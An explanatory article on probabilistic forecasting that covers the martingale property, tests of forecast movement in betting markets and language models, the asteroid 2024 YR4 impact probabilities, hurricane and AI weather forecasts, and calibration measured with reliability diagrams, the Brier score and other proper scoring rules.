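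For a forecast that starts at p and a higher level h, the share of non-events that once reached h is p(1 − h) / h(1 − p). From a 50% start, it falls as follows:

| Level the forecast reached | Share of non-events that once stood there |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2 in 3 |
| 70% | 3 in 7 |
| 80% | 1 in 4 |
| 90% | 1 in 9 |
| 95% | 1 in 19 |
| 99% | 1 in 99 |

If the forecast can jump, these shares become upper limits, because the forecast may jump past the level or never come near it. The forecast that went from 50% to 70% or 30%, and then straight to the outcome, never reached 90% before a non-event.

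By symmetry, one in nine of the events that happen had only a 10% chance at some point. Sports fans remember these as great comebacks. Reversals also occur in the other direction. For example, an asteroid's impact probability can climb for a while before it drops to zero. Someone who collects only reversals will find plenty of them even if every forecast was sound. To judge the forecasts, they would also need to count the 450 events that reached 90% and happened.

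### Do real forecasts move by the right amount?

Because movement should equal uncertainty reduction on average, researchers can test forecasts without knowing what evidence the forecasters had. Augenblick and Rabin applied this test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters moved 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified. People who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others, so excess movement seems to be a stable personal trait.

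They also tested a baseball algorithm that updated each team's chance of winning after every play. Its forecasts moved slightly too little. On Betfair, a large betting exchange, movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal after the researchers removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

That near-equality hid two opposite errors. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) began with an experiment on 500 people. A computer chose one of two decks of cards with equal probability and showed the participant a card from it. If 55% of one deck and 45% of the other were diamonds, for example, seeing a diamond should have raised the participant's estimate of the probability that the card came from the first deck from 50% to 55%.

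Participants reacted too much to weak evidence like this and too little to strong evidence, switching at about 64%. They treated very weak evidence as if it were twice as strong. They also bought too many cards when each one revealed little and too few when each revealed a lot. Augenblick and colleagues favour the explanation that people perceive the strength of evidence imprecisely, so they judge it to be closer to moderate than it is.

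In real markets, nobody can directly observe how strong each piece of evidence is, so the researchers used the time left before settlement as a stand-in. In a close match, an early goal is usually weaker evidence of who will win than a late one, and today's stock prices are weak evidence of where the market will be in three months. The data covered more than 20,000 sporting events on Betfair and 955 expiry dates for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. An option's payoff depends on the level of the index on a set date, so option prices imply probabilities for that level.

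They divided the run-up to each outcome into 24 periods and regressed average movement on average uncertainty reduction. Coherent forecasts would give a slope of 1 and a constant of 0.

| Market | Events | Slope | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 6,584 | 0.918 | 0.0009 |
| Basketball | 5,176 | 0.806 | 0.0018 |
| Baseball | 3,927 | 0.889 | 0.0026 |
| Hockey | 4,123 | 0.945 | 0.0018 |
| American football | 1,390 | 0.912 | 0.0015 |
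| S&P 500 options | 955 | 0.680 | 0.0065 |

The positive constants show that prices moved even when traders were learning almost nothing. A price would produce a constant of 0.0018 by rising 3 points and falling back. The slopes below 1 show that movement increased by less than the strength of the evidence did. In the options market, prices moved too much until about ten trading days before expiry. After that, they moved no more than the evidence justified, and sometimes less.

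Market prices do not exactly match beliefs, and the difference matters most for options, because people pay extra for a contract that pays out when the stock market crashes. When Augenblick and colleagues adjusted for this, the slope rose only to 0.733. The errors are also modest in sport. In the betting markets, overreaction changed to underreaction where a typical revision was about 12 percentage points.

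### Language models that move predictably

Language models can also revise a forecast while they reason about it. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. A separate model read the reasoning and rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly the text favoured "yes" at each stage. The researchers then regressed each change in this rating on the rating before the change. The slope is the Martingale Score, which should be zero if the earlier rating does not predict the direction of the change.

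When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. This means that high ratings tended to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. The average score for forecasting was 0.037. At that rate, the gap between a forecast that began at 80% and one that began at 40% would grow by about 1.5 points with each step of reasoning.

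The effect was stronger for contested opinions, at 0.103. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions instead, the scores were mostly slightly negative and none was statistically significant. Across setups, higher scores were correlated with worse Brier scores in forecasting, but this does not show that one caused the other. The models received no new evidence as they reasoned, so the study measures how they use the information they already have.

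A later study found that models that did receive new evidence made the opposite error and changed their beliefs too much. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five leading models choose batches of experiments on problems such as protein engineering and catalysis, and gave them the results after each batch. The overreaction was largest after the first batch, and it occurred whether the instructions contained the full chemical background or none of it.

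Akke and colleagues also point out that noise in the ratings distorts both kinds of test. If a rating of the starting belief is too high by chance, the next rating will usually be lower, and the model's belief will seem to have fallen. This noise adds false movement and pushes the Martingale Score below zero, so a coherent forecaster can appear to overreact. Akke and colleagues still found overreaction after correcting for the noise. Noise can't explain the positive scores in the earlier study, because it lowers scores.

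### The dispute over election forecasts

The best-known argument about how forecasts should move comes from *Election Predictions as Martingales* (Taleb, 2017). Taleb objected to forecasts that gave Donald Trump a 0.1% to 3% chance of winning the 2016 American presidential election, and to revisions from 48% to 15%. He treats an election forecast as if it were a price in a prediction market. He argues that the more public opinion can still change, the less a lead in the polls predicts the result, so the closer the price should be to 50%. He concludes that the price should also stay near 50% even when the polls move.

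Clayton accepts that greater uncertainty brings the forecast closer to 50% for any given lead, but denies that it makes the forecast more stable. Suppose support for two candidates starts level and then drifts at random. If opinion is twice as volatile, the change still to come is typically twice as large, but so is the lead a candidate has built up by the halfway point. The forecast depends on the ratio of the lead to the remaining change, so the volatility cancels out.

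In this model, the halfway forecast is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, so it has a 30% chance of being below 15% or above 85%, however calm or volatile the electorate is. Clayton notes that Hillary Clinton's chances on FiveThirtyEight, a forecasting site, ranged from 55% to 85% over the last five months, which could easily happen with a coherent forecast.

Taleb and Madeka (2019), in *All roads lead to quantitative finance*, replied that Taleb's paper never mentioned FiveThirtyEight. They said the trouble with FiveThirtyEight's forecasts was abrupt changes over much shorter periods, not a move from 55% to 85% in five months. They also described a trading strategy that exploits a forecaster whose forecast moves too much, by selling when the forecast is above its starting point and buying when it is below.

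If the trader always holds contracts equal to twice the gap between the starting forecast and the current one, the profit is the total movement minus the square of the overall change. A forecast that starts at 50% always ends 50 points away, so the strategy makes money whenever total movement exceeds 0.25. It earns 28 cents on the path 50%, 70%, 0% and loses 12 cents on the path 50%, 70%, 100%. Once the forecast reaches 70%, the first path has a 30% chance and the second has a 70% chance, so the expected profit is zero.

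The strategy is a trader's version of Augenblick and Rabin's equality. It guarantees a profit only if the forecast is certain to move by more than 0.25 in total, which is impossible for a coherent forecaster. Against a forecaster who tends to move too much, it is a good bet but can still lose. Clayton seems right to reply that disagreeing with a forecaster may be profitable but isn't arbitrage.

Taleb and his critics agree that a coherent forecast is a martingale. The remaining question is whether published forecasts are coherent. Polls tend to swing and then return towards their earlier level. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) observes in *On the ethics of pollsters or journalists or political scientists betting* that if forecasters treat each day's polling average as a forecast, the forecast will have the same predictable swings and violate the martingale property. A good model allows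 for this likely reversal, so its forecast moves less when the polls jump.

It is hard to say how much less, because the chance of winning is very sensitive to the expected vote. If a candidate's expected share of a two-party vote is 51%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the chance of winning is about 69%. One more point of expected support raises it to about 84%. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the same gain raises the chance only from 60% to 69%. A forecaster who wants stable probabilities must therefore start with a lot of uncertainty, and Gelman doubts that anyone knows how much is reasonable.

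Readers of Gelman's *More on martingale property of probabilistic forecasts and some other issues* (2020) disagreed about whether one series of forecasts could ever reveal a violation of the martingale property. Some held that any forecast from a Bayesian model is a martingale under that model's own probabilities, so the published numbers can't disprove it. Others replied that predictable swings in a series show that the forecaster ignored something knowable.

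Augenblick and Rabin's cutoffs support the second group, but only in extreme cases, since their test compares the forecasts with real frequencies and not with the forecaster's own model. They also partly support the complaint about abrupt changes. A single drop from 48% to 15% adds 0.11 to total movement, while the same drop in 3-point steps adds only 0.01. But a forecast that began at 50% would need about 19 such single drops to pass 2.07, so one election will seldom settle the matter.

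The trading argument also assumes that forecasters would bet at the probabilities they publish. In 2020, Nate Silver of FiveThirtyEight asked one of Gelman's colleagues for odds of 100 to 1, or even 40 to 1, on Trump winning the popular vote. Gelman replied that he wouldn't be inclined to bet at 99 to 1 on Joe Biden winning it. He also accepted that their model's forecasts for individual states were probably too confident, because some past events that it gave a probability of 0.001 had happened.

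## How fast do real forecasts sharpen?

The martingale property fixes the average change in a coherent forecast, but how quickly the forecast sharpens depends on how fast useful evidence arrives. Asteroid tracking is a clear example, because forecasters can predict an asteroid's path accurately for years ahead from gravity alone, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the measurements.

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, two days after it had passed Earth at about twice the Moon's distance. It was somewhere between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to cause serious local damage. Some orbits consistent with the observations ended in a collision with Earth on 22 December 2032. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025) reports that the probability of a collision rose steadily until it crossed 1% on 27 January. Two days later the International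 Asteroid Warning Network, which coordinates the world's asteroid observers, issued its first official notification of a potential impact.

The figures for the following weeks come from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*, and the last two figures for the Moon come from a later NASA announcement (2026).

| Date | Chance of hitting Earth in 2032 | Chance of hitting the Moon in 2032 |
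|---|---|---|
| Early February 2025 | 2.3% | – |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | – |
| 19 February 2025 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 20 February 2025 | 0.28% | 1% |
| 24 February 2025 | 0.004% | 1.7% |
| After May 2025 | Ruled out | 4.3% |
| 5 March 2026 | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The 3.1% impact probability was the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object the size of asteroid 2024 YR4 or larger. The European Space Agency's own calculation peaked at 2.8% on the same day, according to its *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025).

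*Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) explains which observations changed the estimated probability of impact. Telescopes about two metres across supplied much of the data while the probability was rising. The full moon then stopped observations from 9 to 15 February, and by the time the sky was dark again the asteroid was too faint for most telescopes. The observations that lowered the probability came from some of the largest telescopes on Earth, including the Very Large Telescope in Chile and the Keck Observatory in Hawaii.

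### Why the probability rose before it fell

During the rise, Richard Moissl of ESA told CBS News that the probability was going up although nothing had truly changed. A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose an asteroid will cross a line at an uncertain point, and the forecast for that point is a bell curve centred on the best estimate. The target is 2 units wide, and its centre lies 20 units from the best estimate. If σ is the standard deviation of the curve, then

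P(hit) = Φ(21/σ) − Φ(19/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. As measurements accumulate and σ shrinks, the probability changes as follows:

| Standard deviation | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8% |
| 50 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.006% |

At first the curve is so wide that very little of it covers the target. Narrowing it shifts probability from distant values to values near the target. Once the curve's standard deviation falls below 20, the distance from its center to the target, further narrowing leaves the target in the thin tail, and the target's probability drops sharply.

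This pattern is common. In simulations for *The effect of parallax and cadence on asteroid impact probabilities* (2014), about 30% of asteroids that passed close to Earth had an impact probability above one in a million at some point, though none exceeded 3%. In December 2004, the estimated probability that Apophis, an asteroid more than 300 metres wide, would hit Earth in 2029 reached nearly 3%. A few days later, astronomers found Apophis in images taken three months before its discovery, and these ruled out the impact.

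The rise and fall is consistent with the rule that nobody can predict the direction of a coherent forecast's average change. The example holds the best estimate 20 units from the target throughout, and nobody could know beforehand that it would stay there. New measurements move the estimate as well as narrowing the curve. If they are about to cut the standard deviation from 100 to 20, the forecaster should expect the estimate to shift by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 98, the square root of 100² − 20².

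In about 72% of cases, the estimate ends up far enough from the target that the chance of a hit falls, to 0.07% on average. In the other 28%, the chance rises, to 2.6% on average. The average over all cases is 0.72 × 0.07% + 0.28 × 2.6%, or about 0.8%, the same as before.

Of 1,000 asteroids that start at 0.8%, about 720 will therefore become less worrying at this stage and about 280 more so. Astronomers keep tracking the 280, and newspapers report on them, because nobody has ruled them out. Anyone who follows only these asteroids will think that impact probabilities tend to rise. The probabilities for most of the 280 will later fall to zero too, but about seven of these asteroids should hit. ESA's *How asteroids go from threat to no sweat* (2022) points out that the risk from an asteroid that really is on course to hit would keep growing until it reached 100%.

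*Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025) describes projections of how the impact probability for 2024 YR4 might change with future observations. On 18 February, a coherent projection had to give about a 97% chance that the probability would eventually fall to zero and about a 3% chance that it would rise to 100%.

D'Abramo (2010), in *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements*, proposes a lower impact probability for newly discovered asteroids. He divides the number of asteroids of a given size that hit Earth by the number that monitoring systems list as possible threats. For an asteroid the size of Apophis, this gives less than one in a million, far below the 1 in 38 that those systems first announced. This is a base rate, which treats all listed asteroids of a given size alike and so ignores the measurements that made Apophis more worrying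 than the others. Large asteroids are given probabilities like 1 in 38 too rarely for anyone to check directly whether the published probabilities are calibrated.

### Ruling out the Moon

The same arithmetic applies to the Moon forecast. de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, give the asteroid's predicted position along one axis of a plane through Earth. Before the new observations, the estimate was −269,000 km with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. A lunar impact required a position between −260,500 and −257,870 km. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation has 4.2% of its area in that range, close to NASA's 4.3%.

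The James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid on 18 and 26 February 2026. The new estimate was −280,610 km, with a standard deviation of 720 km, so the nearer edge of the band was 28 standard deviations away. De Wit and his co-authors now expect the asteroid to miss the Moon's centre by about 22,900 km.

The estimate had moved by half the old standard deviation, which is an ordinary revision. If it had moved to the middle of the band, with the same precision, the probability of impact would have risen from about 4% to about 93%. Before the observations, forecasters could not tell whether the probability would rise or fall, but they could be fairly sure that it would end up near 0% or 100%.

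The probability stayed at 4.3% from May 2025 to February 2026, even though the encounter came nine months closer, because no observatory measured the asteroid in that time. The leaders of the Webb observations told NASA (2026) that without the telescope they would have had to wait until 2028. The new data were valuable partly because they nearly doubled the period over which astronomers had tracked the asteroid. A small error in its speed becomes a large error in its position years later, and measurements taken far apart in time determine the speed much better than those taken close together.

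De Wit and his co-authors consider a smaller asteroid, about 10 metres wide, on the same orbit. It would have become too faint for ground-based telescopes in early February 2025, when its chance of hitting Earth was above 1%, and only Webb could have ruled out an impact.

Smithsonian Magazine's *The riskiest asteroid ever is no longer a threat* quotes Richard Binzel, who devised the scale astronomers use to rate asteroid threats, as saying that an asteroid's impact probability is really either zero or one, and that "any number in between is just the space of your uncertainty." Whether or not this is true of the future in general, it describes asteroid forecasting well, because forecasters reduce their uncertainty by measuring the same orbit more precisely.

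### Hurricanes and heatwaves

Weather forecasters also face errors that grow quickly within the forecast. The official record for hurricanes shows how much more accurate forecasts become as the lead time shrinks. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the US National Hurricane Center's forecasts for the 2025 Atlantic season with where the storms actually went. The table gives average errors in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 km).

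| Lead time | Official forecast error | Baseline error | Error reduction | Radius of 2026 forecast cone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 20 | 42 | 52% | 25 |
| 24 hours | 33 | 89 | 63% | 39 |
| 48 hours | 53 | 191 | 72% | 62 |
| 72 hours | 85 | 294 | 71% | 95 |
| 96 hours | 111 | 381 | 71% | 134 |
| 120 hours | 162 | 439 | 63% | 200 |

The baseline is a simple model that uses a storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no information about the surrounding atmosphere. Forecasters call the percentage reduction in error relative to this baseline "skill". The official forecasts are most accurate at 12 hours, but their skill is lowest then, because a storm's current motion is a good guide to where it will be 12 hours later.

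The last column shows a probabilistic forecast based on these errors. The Center draws a cone around a storm's predicted track using a circle for each lead time, sized so that it would have contained two-thirds of the official errors over the past five years. The circle's radius shrinks from 200 nautical miles at five days ahead to 39 at one day, so its area shrinks by a factor of about 26. Even with perfect calibration, the storm's centre would fall outside a given circle a third of the time.

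Errors in forecasts of storm tracks one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades. In 2025 an AI ensemble from Google DeepMind was slightly more accurate than the official Atlantic track forecasts up to three days ahead, and slightly less accurate at five days. At 48 hours, its average error was 41 nautical miles, against 49 for the official forecasts of the same storms. Forecasts of wind strength that year had errors above the five-year average at every lead time, partly because many storms strengthened unusually fast.

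AI ensembles have also overtaken the leading physics-based ensemble, ECMWF's, in forecasting temperature. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two AI models with ECMWF's ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022, using a score that evaluates the whole forecast distribution. Three days ahead, WeatherNext2 scored 25% better than ECMWF's raw ensemble and WeatherGen scored 17% better. Statistical correction improved ECMWF's forecasts by 14%.

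In forecasts of extreme heat, the AI models' improvement over the raw physics-based ensemble fell from about 30% at 12 hours to 14–18% at five days. The physics-based ensemble's forecasts were also sharper than the evidence justified, especially at short lead times, when people are most likely to rely on them. The spread among its members was only 65–70% as large as its errors warranted, rising to about 88% at five days. Between 39% and 45% of record-breaking temperatures were higher than any of its members predicted, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext2.

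Earlier studies had found that physics-based models predicted extremes better than AI models. Wessel and colleagues attribute this largely to comparisons of point forecasts. An AI model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the mean of the possible outcomes, which is milder than the most extreme of them. A single run of a physics-based model gives one possible state of the atmosphere, which may be extreme. Comparing the two therefore confuses a difference in the kind of forecast with a difference in quality.

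For wind, the ranking is reversed. Kocsis and Baran found that ECMWF's physics-based ensemble had an advantage at every lead time from 1 to 15 days, but after statistical correction the advantage was significant mostly at short lead times. The two studies used different AI models, periods and weather variables, so they don't support a general claim that either kind of ensemble sharpens faster.

### The two-week limit

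Errors in weather forecasts grow because the atmosphere is chaotic. Suppose a forecast becomes no better than the base rate once its error reaches a certain size. If the error in tonight's estimate of the atmosphere's state is an eighth of that size and doubles every five days, the forecast will have some skill for three doublings, or 15 days. Halving tonight's error would extend this to 20 days. Each further halving would add another five days, so on these assumptions there is no fixed limit to how far ahead a forecast can have skill.

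The traditional argument for a limit also relies on errors growing faster at smaller scales. Better instruments can remove the large errors, but the small ones that remain double more quickly and soon spread to larger scales. Suppose the first halving of the error extends the forecast by five days, and each later halving adds half as much as the one before. Then all the improvements together can't add more than ten days.

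Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, though people usually credit it to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who described this kind of error growth in 1969. Charney's group found that errors doubled in five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere, and extrapolated from there. Later critics argued that Lorenz's 1969 model leaves out processes that matter for estimating the limit, a criticism Lorenz eventually acknowledged.

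More recent estimates are a little longer. One study found that cutting today's starting errors by a factor of ten would extend forecast skill in the mid-latitudes to about 15 days. In detailed simulations that compare two nearly identical atmospheres, the differences stop growing after about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging an ensemble, which cancels some of the random error, can extend skill to about 23 days.

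### Better starting points, found afterwards

Vonich and Hakim asked whether any starting state would have produced a good long-range forecast, and searched for one using the weather that followed. They used GraphCast, an AI forecasting model from Google DeepMind. They began with the standard reconstruction of the atmosphere on a given date in 2020, ran the forecast, and measured its errors against the actual weather. Then they calculated how a small change to each starting value would have altered the total error, adjusted all the values to reduce it, and ran the forecast again. They repeated this many times, first fitting two days of weather and then extending the period three days at a time.

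They did this for 732 starting times, fitting 14 days of weather for each. Ten days ahead, the average squared error was 86% lower than in ordinary GraphCast forecasts, with reductions for individual forecasts ranging from 77% to 91%. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted 32 days. The resulting forecasts for day 15 were about as accurate as ordinary forecasts for day 5. These forecasts remained practically useful for 27.5 days by a common standard, and had some statistically detectable skill until day 33.

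The result shows that better starting states exist, at least for this model, but not that anyone could have found them on the starting date, because the search used the weather that the forecast was supposed to predict. Similarly, after the event anyone can identify the member of an ordinary ensemble that came closest to the actual weather. That member existed the night before, but nothing then distinguished it from the other 50.

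Chaos makes small changes to a forecast grow quickly. This spoils ordinary forecasts, but it lets researchers who already know the outcome steer a forecast towards it with very small adjustments. In a separate test, Vonich and Hakim found that small differences between GraphCast forecasts doubled about once a day after the third day. At that rate, a tiny change grows about 16,000-fold in 14 days. Longer forecasts need finer adjustments, and beyond 14 days the researchers had to calculate with more decimal places.

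Still, some of the adjustments probably corrected real errors in the standard reconstruction of the atmosphere. The adjusted states contained only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather they had to reproduce, too few to store that weather directly. On average, the adjustments also strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Other research suggests that the standard reconstruction makes this circulation too weak.

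Other changes compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error in its four-day forecasts fell by an average of 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. The comparison probably understates how much the changes corrected real errors in the starting states, because Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data.

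Vonich and Hakim argue that if small-scale errors inevitably ruined forecasts within two weeks, no starting state should produce forecasts that match the real atmosphere so well. This is a serious challenge to the traditional limit, but GraphCast is a poor test of the mechanism behind it. The version they used has a one-degree grid, about 110 km at the equator, which is too coarse to represent the small-scale processes that are supposed to produce the fast-growing errors. They also define the limit differently, as the lead time beyond which adjusting the starting state no longer reduces the error. The traditional definition concerns how long two almost identical atmospheres stay alike, and a forecaster who can't tell them apart at the start still has to allow for both.

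A forecaster could use the discovery only by working out the corrections from information available when the forecast is made. The simplest method would be to apply the same average correction every day, but when Vonich and Hakim tried this with the average of their 732 adjustments, it reduced the error by only 1–2% over 30 days. Reusing the previous day's correction would not help much either, because the adjustments for temperature, wind and pressure patterns lost most of their resemblance to earlier ones within a day or two. Nearly all of the improvement came from corrections specific to each starting date, and nobody yet has a way to calculate those before the weather arrives.

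## How is calibration measured?

Once a hurricane has passed, forecasters can measure the error of a track forecast in nautical miles. A 70% chance of rain has no comparable error, because the forecast allows for both a wet day and a dry one. Foster and Hart (2022) point out in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* that tomorrow's weather cannot prove a forecaster wrong if the forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, so a long record is needed to do that.

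A single wet day is some evidence for a forecast of 70% over one of 35%, because rain was twice as likely under the first. But it favours a forecast of 99% even more, and whoever made that forecast may be far too confident. To check the 70%, someone has to collect many forecasts of 70% and count how often it rained.

### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram shows this count for every probability the forecaster uses. The horizontal axis gives the stated probability, and the vertical axis gives the share of events with that forecast that happened. If it rained on 68 of 100 days given a 70% chance of rain, the diagram has a point at 70% across and 68% up. Perfect calibration would put every point on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means events happened less often than the forecaster said.

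Events that political and economic pundits forecast can happen much less often than their probabilities imply. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65% probability to good outcomes that happened 15% of the time. Pessimists gave a 70% probability to bad outcomes that happened 12% of the time.

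A small gap between the forecast probability and the observed frequency may be luck. If 100 independent events each have a 70% chance of happening, as forecast, the number that happen has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.6. About 19 times in 20, the observed frequency will be between 61% and 79%, so a result of 63% gives little reason to doubt the forecaster. With 1,000 forecasts the range narrows to 67–73%, and narrowing it to 69–71% takes about 8,000.

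How much the results can vary by chance depends heavily on whether the outcomes are independent. Suppose the 100 forecasts cover ten neighbouring towns on ten days, and the towns always share the same weather. Then there are only ten separate cases, and anything from four to nine wet days would be unremarkable.

Foster and Hart reproduce a plot from FiveThirtyEight in which 107,962 forecasts of 10% came true 9% of the time. If the forecasts were all independent, chance would explain a gap of only about 0.2 percentage points. But a site that updates its forecast for the same election every day adds many forecasts and only one outcome, so chance could probably explain a much larger gap. An error of one percentage point would hardly matter to most users.

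Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, add a band around the diagonal of the reliability diagram to show how much the curve could vary by chance. For small and medium samples, their software simulates the outcomes many times, assuming that the forecast probabilities are correct, and draws the band to contain 90% of the simulated frequencies at each point. A curve well outside the band is evidence of miscalibration. The method assumes that the cases are independent, or at least interchangeable.

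### The Brier score

A forecaster who always gives the base rate will have a perfect reliability diagram with a single point. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also reflects how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100, and four people have forecast every day:

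- Anna gives 10% on 50 days, of which 5 are wet, and 50% on the other 50, of which 25 are wet.
- Ben gives 30% every day.
- Clara divides the days exactly as Anna does, but says 0% and 60%.
- Dev gives 75% on every wet day and 25% on every dry day.

On the days when Anna says 10%, the squared error is 0.81 for each of the 5 wet days and 0.01 for each of the 45 dry ones, a total of 4.5. On each of the other 50 days it is 0.25, a total of 12.5. Anna's Brier score is therefore 17/100, or 0.17.

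In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy divided the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency of rain on the days given that probability. Despite the name, a lower value is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the base rate, so it is high when the forecaster separates days with very different chances of rain. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.3 × 0.7, and depends only on the events.

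Anna's reliability term is 0, because it rained on 10% of the days when she forecast 10% and on 50% of the days when she forecast 50%. Her resolution is ½ × (0.1 − 0.3)² + ½ × (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.17, the same Brier score as before.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (10% or 50%) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
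| Ben (always 30%) | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Clara (0% or 60%) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Dev (25% or 75%) | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Someone who knows the outcomes | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |

Anna and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, and Anna's better score comes entirely from resolution. Clara sorts the days into the same two groups as Anna, so her more extreme numbers don't improve resolution, and they worsen reliability by 0.01. Dev is the worst calibrated of the four, since it rains on every day given a 75% chance, but has easily the best score. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, use a forecaster like Dev to show that someone can sort the days perfectly and still be miscalibrated.

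Zhu and Ebert note that statisticians can always correct reliability afterwards, at least in principle, but can't improve resolution this way. Once the record shows how often the event followed each of Clara's forecasts, anyone can read her 0% as 10% and her 60% as 50%, and so match Anna's score. Relabelling won't help Ben, because he has put all 100 days in one group.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, uses relabelling to simplify the calculation of the Brier score's parts. Clara's reliability term is her original score minus her relabelled score (0.18 − 0.17 = 0.01). Her resolution term is Ben's score minus her relabelled score (0.21 − 0.17 = 0.04), and the uncertainty term is Ben's score (0.21). The same method works for scores other than Brier's.

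Relabelling forecasts with the frequencies observed afterwards makes them look better than they could have been at the time. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds that the parts of the score calculated from a sample give too optimistic an estimate of the score a forecaster could reach by recalibration. In the extreme case, a forecaster never states the same probability twice, so each "frequency" is a single outcome, either 0 or 1, and the relabelled forecasts get a perfect score of 0.

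Because of the uncertainty term, Brier scores are comparable only between forecasts of the same events. In a desert where it rains on 1% of days, someone with no skill can say 1% every day and score about 0.01, which is far better than Anna's score.

### Why forecasters should state what they believe

Squaring the error makes honesty the best policy. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q, the expected Brier score is

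p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the forecast, so the expected score is lowest when q equals p. This makes the Brier score a strictly proper scoring rule. The plain distance between forecast and outcome is not proper, because for a forecaster who believes 70%, the expected distance is 0.42 after saying 70% but only 0.30 after saying 100%. A contest scored by distance would therefore encourage exaggeration.

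The formula also connects the score to sharpness. When a calibrated forecaster gives a probability of p, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p), the variance implied by the forecast. Averaging this over the 100 days gives 0.17 for Anna and 0.21 for Ben, which equals their actual scores. For Clara, the average is 0.12, but the actual score is 0.18.

Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating density forecasts*, proves for any proper score that the sharpest calibrated forecast has the best expected score and is the ideal forecast for the information available. This supports the aim of maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which Gneiting and colleagues had proposed partly as a conjecture.

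The proof requires a measure of sharpness that matches the score. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (Syrjänen, 2025) proposes a measure that runs from 0 for equal probabilities to 1 for certainty. With two outcomes, it is the gap between their probabilities. Ben's forecasts have a sharpness of 0.4 every day, and Anna's average is also 0.4 (0.8 on half the days and 0 on the rest). They are equally sharp by this measure, although Anna has the better Brier score. The measure can describe a forecast before anyone knows the outcome, but it isn't a substitute for a score.

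### Other scoring rules

The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a probability of 1% and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.98 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. If a forecaster gave the event a probability of 0%, the logarithmic score is infinite.

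On the 100 days, Anna averages 0.51 and Ben 0.61. Clara's average is infinite, because it rained on five days when she had forecast a 0% chance of rain. Whether an infinite score is fair depends on how people use the forecasts. Someone who would bet everything on a 0% forecast needs the harsher score, but a slight miscalibration near zero may make no difference to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

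For a quantity such as tomorrow's high, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to a whole distribution. Any threshold turns the distribution into a yes-or-no forecast, such as the probability that the high will be 20°C or less. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores over all thresholds:

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{x ≤ y})² dy

Here F(y) is the forecast probability of a value at or below y, x is the outcome, and 1{x ≤ y} equals 1 when the outcome is at or below y and 0 otherwise. The result has the same units as the quantity being forecast. For a point forecast it equals the absolute error, so it can be used to compare point forecasts directly with distributions.

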